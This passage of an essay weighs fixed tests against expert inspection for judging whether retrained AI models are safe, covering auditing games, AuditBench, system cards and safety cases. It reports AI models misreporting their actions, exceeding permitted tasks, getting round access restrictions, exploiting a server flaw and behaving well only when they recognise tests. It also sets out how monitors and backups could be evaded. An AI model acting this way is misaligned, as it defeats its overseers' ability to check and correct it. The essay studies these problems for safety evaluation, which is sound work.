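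The repairs may also have harmed the model in ways the study was too small to detect. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, which they checked with 200 to 300 questions each on knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions. Instruction-following scores fell after all ten repairs, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. All ten still passed, because samples of this size cannot reliably distinguish a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points from chance. Chen and colleagues say the check rules out a collapse in abilities but does not show that they are unchanged.

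In a last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, from before most of Anthropic's own safety training. The best of more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours scored 65% on a Petri audit covering all ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. That is close for about 2,400 training examples. But the 65% is again the best of many attempts, and this time Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the audit score itself.

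Chen and colleagues did not test whether any of the repairs would survive long training on other tasks, which commercial models usually go through. Their method also requires an existing test for the fault, and new or very rare faults have none.

### Expert inspection

Specialists who inspect a model talk to it at length without starting from a fixed list of questions, vary the circumstances and follow up anything odd. They may also search its training data for material that could have taught it something unwanted, or study its internal activity while it answers. A common technique for studying that activity is the sparse autoencoder, which separates it into thousands of features, some corresponding to recognisable topics.

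To find out whether inspection works, researchers need models whose faults they know. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic proposed an auditing game, in which one team trains a model to pursue a hidden goal and keep it secret, and other teams try to discover the goal. They ran the game with several research teams. Such a game can show that a particular team found a particular goal, but people can play it only once before they know the answer, and there are too few skilled auditors to produce reliable averages.

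*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes how Anthropic researchers had AI agents play auditing games, because an agent can start the same game hundreds of times with no memory of the last attempt. The researchers built three agents, each for a different job.

| Agent | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Find the hidden goal in the model from the human teams' game | Succeeded in 13% of attempts, or 42% when many copies pooled their findings |
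| Test builder | Write a test for a behaviour that researchers name | 88% of its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it |
| Explorer | Hold hundreds of conversations and collect worrying ones | Found 7 of 10 planted behaviours |

Pooling helped because the investigator tended to fix on its first idea. It did best with tools for studying the model's internal activity and for searching the training data by meaning. The explorer's figure understates the human work involved, because a person still had to read the many conversations it picked out. The test builder had the easiest job, since it was told what to look for. The researchers developed and tested the investigator on the same game, so its success rate may be lower on other models.

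*AuditBench* is a larger trial. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in 56 versions of one openly available model and had an AI investigator examine each version 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. The investigator could name up to ten suspected behaviours, and it succeeded if any of them was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded about 37% of the time. The best tools raised this above 50%. They used a second model to write a wide variety of prompts, including messages that different kinds of users might send. The investigator caught the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers because its tone changed in reply to an invented message from one of them.

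Tools for studying the model's internal workings gave mixed results. The best of them, a system that answers questions about another model's internal activity, raised the success rate from 0% to 88% for one group of models that opposed AI regulation. It helped little or not at all with many other behaviours, and its answers were sometimes too vague to follow up.

More evidence does not always lead to a better verdict, because the investigator can fail to recognise a fault that a tool reveals. The investigator often used a good tool five or ten times and then went back to ordinary conversation, or followed a false lead from another tool. Sometimes it saw the planted behaviour but took it for an incidental quirk.

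The success rates can be used to estimate how likely a model that passes inspection is to be faulty. If 10 in 100 retrained models still have a hidden fault and inspection finds half of those faults, five faulty models remain among the 95 that pass. A model that passes then has about a 5% chance of being faulty, down from 10%. If inspection finds only 37% of faults, the chance is about 6.5%. Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than accidental ones, and nobody has a large collection of accidental faults to test this with.

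### How Anthropic reached a verdict on Claude Opus 5.5

Developers have to use all this to decide whether to release a model. Anthropic publishes its reasons in system cards. The alignment assessment in one of these cards covers whether the model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It includes both open-ended inspection and measurement, drawing on reports from staff who tried the model, monitoring of its use inside the company, a review of the training data and an automated audit of its behaviour.

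Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, had the best audit results of any Anthropic model so far. According to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, the audit has roughly 2,000 scenarios, and the model did better than other recent Claude models on nearly every measure. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), it was also much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to go beyond its instructions. Outside organisations also tested it before release. Anthropic had extended its own tests to longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations based on real incidents, but acknowledged that the testing still had limits.

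Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that, when the model worked as an agent without the usual extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. In long conversations, it handled biological weapons better but surveillance and covert influence campaigns worse. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning the model pursuing unintended aims, to be "low".

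That was the same rating as three weeks earlier, even though the audit scores were the best yet. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had raised the risk rating from "very low" to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain about its models' behaviour. Audit scores do not translate directly into a rating of "low" or "very low".

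The verdict instead comes from a chain of argument that engineers would call a safety case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that their known faults would do little harm, and that a severe fault affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It bases the last claim partly on experience with earlier models and partly on the alignment assessment. The report also lists ways the argument could fail. Models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and faults that appear only in certain circumstances may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

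This procedure has weak points, according to *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* (2026), a critique of an earlier model's assessment. It argues that a model may not write down all its reasoning, so monitoring the written reasoning can miss things, and that Anthropic underestimates how often models recognise tests. It adds that most of the evaluators belong to the same family of models as the one they evaluate, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The critique accepts that none of this shows that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. The point about shared assumptions also applies to the Petri audits that Chen and colleagues ran on their small models, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both questioner and judge.

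In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the misalignment risk of Mythos 5.2, a later and more capable Claude model, is still low. But he calls such assessments "a function of vibes", because the company collects a great deal of data and then forms an overall impression. Anthropic based its argument on a list of changes since the previous model. It conceded that Mythos 5.2 was better at acting covertly and that this weakened some of its claims, but held that its conclusions had enough other support. Mowshowitz worries that if each small change seems acceptable on its own, the company may keep using an argument that is no longer credible.

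People still find faults when they use the models outside planned tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, got round restrictions on access to data, or exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal effects. According to HuffPost Greece's article *Anthropic*, the company later postponed the start of the first training stage of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its alignment standards and its protection of model weights first. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no safety incident had prompted the delay.

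### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In the same month, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reached the opposite verdict on GPT-6.1 Astra. It said on 28 September that it would not release the model, which it had planned to launch in October. The company already had an alignment evaluation, described in its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, that can stop a model before its own staff start to use it. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor in internal tests. In some tests it did not accurately report what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its permitted task without checking first.

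Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety work, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on telling users what it had done. Jain also said every safety decision involves a trade-off. So people had to decide how much deception was too much, using the test results as evidence.

Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will look for the cause of the problems and build later versions on the same base model, with further training that rewards the right behaviour. If OpenAI trains the next version on the scenarios that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, it will need new scenarios to check whether the retraining worked, because a better score on the old ones would be weak evidence that the fault is gone.

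## Does the evidence on offenders apply to retrained AI?

The evidence on offenders applies partly to retrained AI. A fixed test has most of the advantages of an actuarial score when developers already know about a fault and it appears often. When a fault is rare, serious and not yet described, most of the statistical case for a fixed test no longer applies, because nobody has a record of what similar models later did. Experts then have to judge, but the offender research gives reasons to structure their judgment and check how often they are right.

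Few writers have connected the two subjects. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, apply Meehl's finding to the evaluation of AI answers. They read it as evidence against unstructured judgment only, and conclude that expertise is most reliable when turned into explicit procedures. Recht calls today's AI a descendant of the actuarial table, but he is writing about AI as the forecaster. Neither work examines whether the conditions behind Meehl's result hold when the forecast is about an AI model. Applying those conditions to retrained models is therefore an inference from the offender research.

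### The conditions, one at a time

Statistical rules do best when someone has fixed a few possible outcomes beforehand. A developer can do this for a known fault, such as agreeing with a user's false statement, but not for the general question of whether a model is safe. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. In limited use inside the company, the model got around restrictions in ways that existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model further and added monitoring before restoring limited access. The company could measure the improvement only because the failures had already happened, and it concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

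Developers can collect better data on a retrained AI model than psychologists have on a prisoner. A prison file contains what officials chose to write down, whereas a developer can keep every word a model produced and every action it took. The developer can also run the same model again from the same starting point with one detail changed, which no psychologist can do with a prisoner. OpenAI published guidelines for training its most capable models in September 2026. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they recommend storing these records so that nobody can alter them. The records may still omit the model's reasons. The guidelines therefore keep automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, since a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to leave out any reasoning that looks bad.

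Actuarial prediction needs many past cases with known outcomes, and this is the condition that retrained AI most clearly fails to meet. Burgess had records of 3,000 different men, whereas testing one model in 3,000 conversations is like observing one prisoner 3,000 times. To build a table like his, a developer would need many retrained models and a record of how each behaved in use. If a company had released 20 such models and 3 later showed a serious fault, the rate would be 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 36%. Dividing the 20 models by test score would leave only a handful in each group. Tools for assessing terrorist offenders also have too few past cases to draw on.

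Researchers can produce large numbers of retrained models, as the 1,601 repair attempts by Chen and colleagues' agents show, but the outcome in that study was the result of another test. Outcomes in ordinary use are easier to measure for common faults. If a million people use a model, its developer can learn within days how often it flatters them and compare that rate with the one the test predicted. A company that did this for every version would eventually have an actuarial table for flattery.

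A finished model is steadier than a person, because its weights stay the same until someone trains it again, but its successors may differ a great deal. According to OpenAI, earlier models that met a restriction would simply stop, while the long-running model often kept trying. An actuarial table built on the earlier models would therefore have been wrong about how the later one responded to restrictions. New versions also arrive quickly. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, points out that OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra. A three-year follow-up, common in research on prisoners, would span many generations of models.

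An average score may not distinguish a forecaster who flagged a rare disaster from one who missed it. Suppose a developer releases 1,000 versions of an AI and one causes a disaster. One forecaster gives every version a 0% chance of disaster, for a total squared error of 1. Another gives 10% to twenty versions, including the bad one, and 0% to the rest. Her false alarms add 19 × 0.01 and the bad version adds 0.81, so her total is also 1. Their Brier scores, which average the squared errors, are therefore identical, though only the second forecaster gave the developer a reason to look harder at the bad version.

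Recht's proof also covers scores that weight each error by its severity, so a statistician could count one disaster as heavily as a million small mistakes. The best forecast would still depend on a rate that nobody knows. The stakes are also higher than in any single parole decision. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, thinks a major loss of control over AI would do far more harm than a nuclear meltdown.

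Offender research suggests a sixth condition, that the subject does not adjust its answers to suit the test. Past convictions are useful partly because a prisoner cannot change them to please the assessor. A model's test results all come from behaviour under observation, and Robinson worries that the latest models may recognise an alignment test, do well on it and behave differently in use. Suppose a retrained model misbehaves in 2% of the situations it takes to be real and in none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises nine test scenarios in ten, it will fail 0.2% of them. Running ten times as many scenarios would make that estimate more precise without correcting the error. OpenAI's guidelines call for tracking how often models recognise tests, with thresholds that block a model from going further. A model may recognise an inspector's conversation just as easily, so expert judgment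 has the same problem.

### The case for letting measurement decide

If a test doesn't decide whether a retrained model is released, the people who decide usually work for the company that wants to release it. Murrie and colleagues found that forensic experts' scores shifted towards the side they thought had hired them. A pass mark that the company fixes before anyone sees the results can't be changed later to suit a launch date. A test also takes little work to repeat after each round of retraining, so it is the better choice even if inspectors are equally accurate.

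Outsiders can also check a pass mark. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. But she also writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that training may only have taught models to do well on the benchmarks.

Supporters of measurement can answer some of these complaints with better tests. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports, from an Anthropic paper of November 2026, that single questions and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves in real use. For example, a model may refuse a harmful request but comply after the user gradually changes the context. Tests can include such conversations. Goldfarb and colleagues publish their standards but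 not their test sets, to stop companies from training on the questions. They keep about 65% of the questions the same to compare results over time, and replace the rest as the subject changes. A model may still recognise that it is being tested.

Supporters of measurement don't have to claim that passing a test proves a model is safe. A company could treat a failed test as enough to stop a release, and a pass as removing only one objection to it.

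### The case for letting inspectors decide

Someone can accept Meehl's result in full and still prefer expert inspection, because he left open-ended questions to clinicians. What a model might do that nobody has thought of is an open-ended question. Inspectors can follow up an odd remark, change the circumstances and notice a rare fact that should override a prediction, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. Goldfarb and colleagues say that experts also notice different things from novices. A novice may judge a medical answer by its tone or length, while a clinician checks whether it recognises an emergency.

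Inspectors of AI could also learn faster than parole interviewers, because an inspector who suspects a fault can run the same conversation fifty times in an afternoon. This provides the quick feedback that Kahneman and Klein call for, at least when the suspicion is right. If the fault stays hidden, the inspector learns nothing. Feedback is slowest on verdicts of "safe", which matter most for a release.

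### Putting experts inside a structure

A third position keeps the expert's judgment but sets the steps in advance. Goldfarb and colleagues did this to evaluate AI answers about the news. They interviewed senior practitioners about specific answers, turned their recurring reasoning into written standards with rating scales, and had other experts apply the standards. They then adjusted a language model to reproduce the ratings. On neutrality, the experts' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.72. The model scored 0.86 against their consensus on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when the model misses cases or raises false alarms.

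This trial used the experts' ratings as the correct answers, so it shows that a machine can copy structured experts, much as Goldberg's formulas copied psychologists, but it cannot show that the experts were right. The team works with Forum AI, which is building these judges, and has not yet tested the method on safety.

The leading proposal for decisions about whole systems is the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a structured argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable models adopt them. The UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) asks for a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" tied to a given use and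 environment. Anthropic used that definition when it sketched some safety cases of its own, and noted that a full case could run to hundreds of pages.

*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) describes how a designer manages a system's risks from development until the system is retired. The designer first draws a boundary around the system to make clear which risks they must answer for, then states the conditions in which people will use it. Next, the designer gathers evidence, estimates how likely and how serious each harm is, and adds protections.

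A developer might retrain a model that used to delete files without permission, and then want staff to use it to maintain the company's software.

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The model now rarely deletes files without permission | Failure rates before and after retraining, on new scenarios | It recognises the scenarios as tests |
| If it tries, a monitor will stop it | Past incidents, run again with the monitor on | It finds a way to disguise the deletion |
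| If the monitor misses it, staff can restore the files | Practice runs with the backups | It can reach the backups |

If each protection fails one time in ten and the failures are unrelated, all three fail together one time in 1,000. But if whatever lets the model past the monitor also gives it access to the backups, the last two protections fail together and the figure rises to one in 100. Measurement can supply the evidence in the middle column, but an expert has to judge whether the failures are related and whether the table is missing a row.

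An AI safety case resembles structured professional judgment, in which an assessor works through a required list, explains their reasoning and gives a final opinion. This is only partly encouraging. Researchers could show that summary risk ratings work because they knew what the patients did afterwards, but nobody yet has a similar set of outcomes to compare with the verdicts of AI safety cases.

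### OpenAI's version and its critics

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, would require structured safety documents, called safety cases, before any frontier run of reinforcement learning continues. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the successful attempts. The safety cases should cover how training shapes the model's aims, how its surroundings contain it and how monitors watch it. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and admits they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

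According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, a colleague who did not write the safety case must write a dissent that looks for holes in it and estimates the risk independently, and the training team must reply. Clinicians' judgments rarely get this kind of review. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the training run. This differs from probation officers' overrides because one person can stop a run but cannot approve it alone. A needless veto delays training but doesn't take away anyone's liberty, so a company can tolerate more false alarms than a court should.

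The guidelines cover only training. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that safety cases were in use and that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage, from sealed research environments to staff use and then public use.

OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors, which Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months to assess four claims:

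- Training did not reward subversion, meaning covert work against the developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring subversion out.
- Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These are fixed questions that experts must answer by judgment. Apollo will publish its conclusions and limitations. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of an earlier pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

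Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that safety cases can control the speed of AI development. He argues that blocking only dangerous releases may be too late, and that it does nothing about rivals stealing a company's research. OpenAI's September guidelines partly address his concern about timing because they apply during training. It is harder to answer his objection that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgment while under pressure to approve, and companies might carry on as before "with a stamp of approval".

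Long has a similar doubt. He studies at the University of York, where researchers specialise in safety assurance, and thinks that applying the field's methods to advanced AI runs into unsolved scientific questions. The difficulty starts with the British definition, which requires a given use in a given environment, while a general-purpose model has no single use or environment.

Mowshowitz is more favourable. He thinks OpenAI's list would be a great improvement if the company carried it out in full, but would still not be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He distrusts arguments that enumerate the remaining risks, presumably because a risk nobody thought of will not be on the list. He also wants the company to count an attempt as an incident even when a safeguard stopped it. A company that counts only successful attempts will overestimate how well its models behave. Records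 of reoffending have the same weakness, since they omit undetected crimes.

These criticisms do not support either of the other positions. Without a safety case, the reviewers' judgment would be just as unprincipled and harder to see. Westover's objection is a reason not to treat an approved case as proof of safety.

### Scoring the inspectors

Meehl wanted someone to count how often confident clinicians were right, and researchers can check inspectors of retrained AI the same way. They would give the inspectors a mix of retrained models, some with planted faults, and ask for the probability that each has a fault before revealing the answer. The mix must include sound models, because otherwise an inspector who suspected every model would always be right. Researchers should also run a fixed test on the same models. Most of the older studies of clinicians did not compare them with a fixed test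 on the same cases.

Suppose an inspector finds 60% of the planted faults and wrongly suspects 20% of the sound models, while a fixed test finds 50% and wrongly flags 5%. The table applies these invented rates to 1,000 retrained models, of which 100 are faulty. The last row assumes the inspector's mistakes are unrelated to the test's.

| Who can block a model | Models blocked | Share of these that are faulty | Faulty share of models that pass |
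|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector | 240 | 25% | 5.3% |
| Fixed test | 95 | 53% | 5.5% |
| Either one | 296 | 27% | 2.8% |

The test's alarms are more often correct than the inspectors', but the two let faulty models through at almost the same rate. Letting either one block a model halves the number of faulty models released but causes many more false alarms. A company that fears a missed fault more than a delay should use both. If the inspectors also recorded each time they disagreed with the test, the company could learn which kinds of disagreement to trust.

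The same records should cover real releases. A verdict of "low" risk cannot be scored, just as the calibration of a "moderate" rating on the HCR-20 cannot be checked. An inspector could instead state the chance that staff will discover a new serious fault within three months. Such faults are common enough to count, though they are weak evidence about catastrophes.

### Faults that nobody planted

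A good score on planted faults shows that an inspector can find the kinds of faults researchers know how to plant. Researchers usually plant a fault by deliberately training a model on a particular behaviour. An accidental fault may be spread across many behaviours or appear only during long tasks, and it may not have a name yet. Inspectors who do many of these tests may also learn to recognise signs that a fault was planted.

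The difference could be large without affecting the score. If the inspector in the table found only 20% of accidental faults, they would suspect faulty models no more often than sound ones. Of the 800 models that passed, 80 (10%) would be faulty, the same share as before the inspection. The VRAG-R's published rates failed in Alberta for a similar reason.

A company could partly test inspectors by giving them an earlier model whose faults were discovered only in use, provided the inspectors had not heard about those faults. OpenAI already tests its monitors against recorded incidents, according to Business Standard. Such tests are closer to real conditions than tests with planted faults, but they leave out faults that nobody has found.

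Two teams testing a model separately could give a rough idea of how many faults remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from the overlap between two catches. If one team finds 12 faults, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6, or 20. The teams have found 16 between them, which leaves about four. The method assumes that every fault is equally easy to find. If some faults are hard for both teams to find, the estimate will be too low, and a model that hides a fault from one team will probably hide it from the other.
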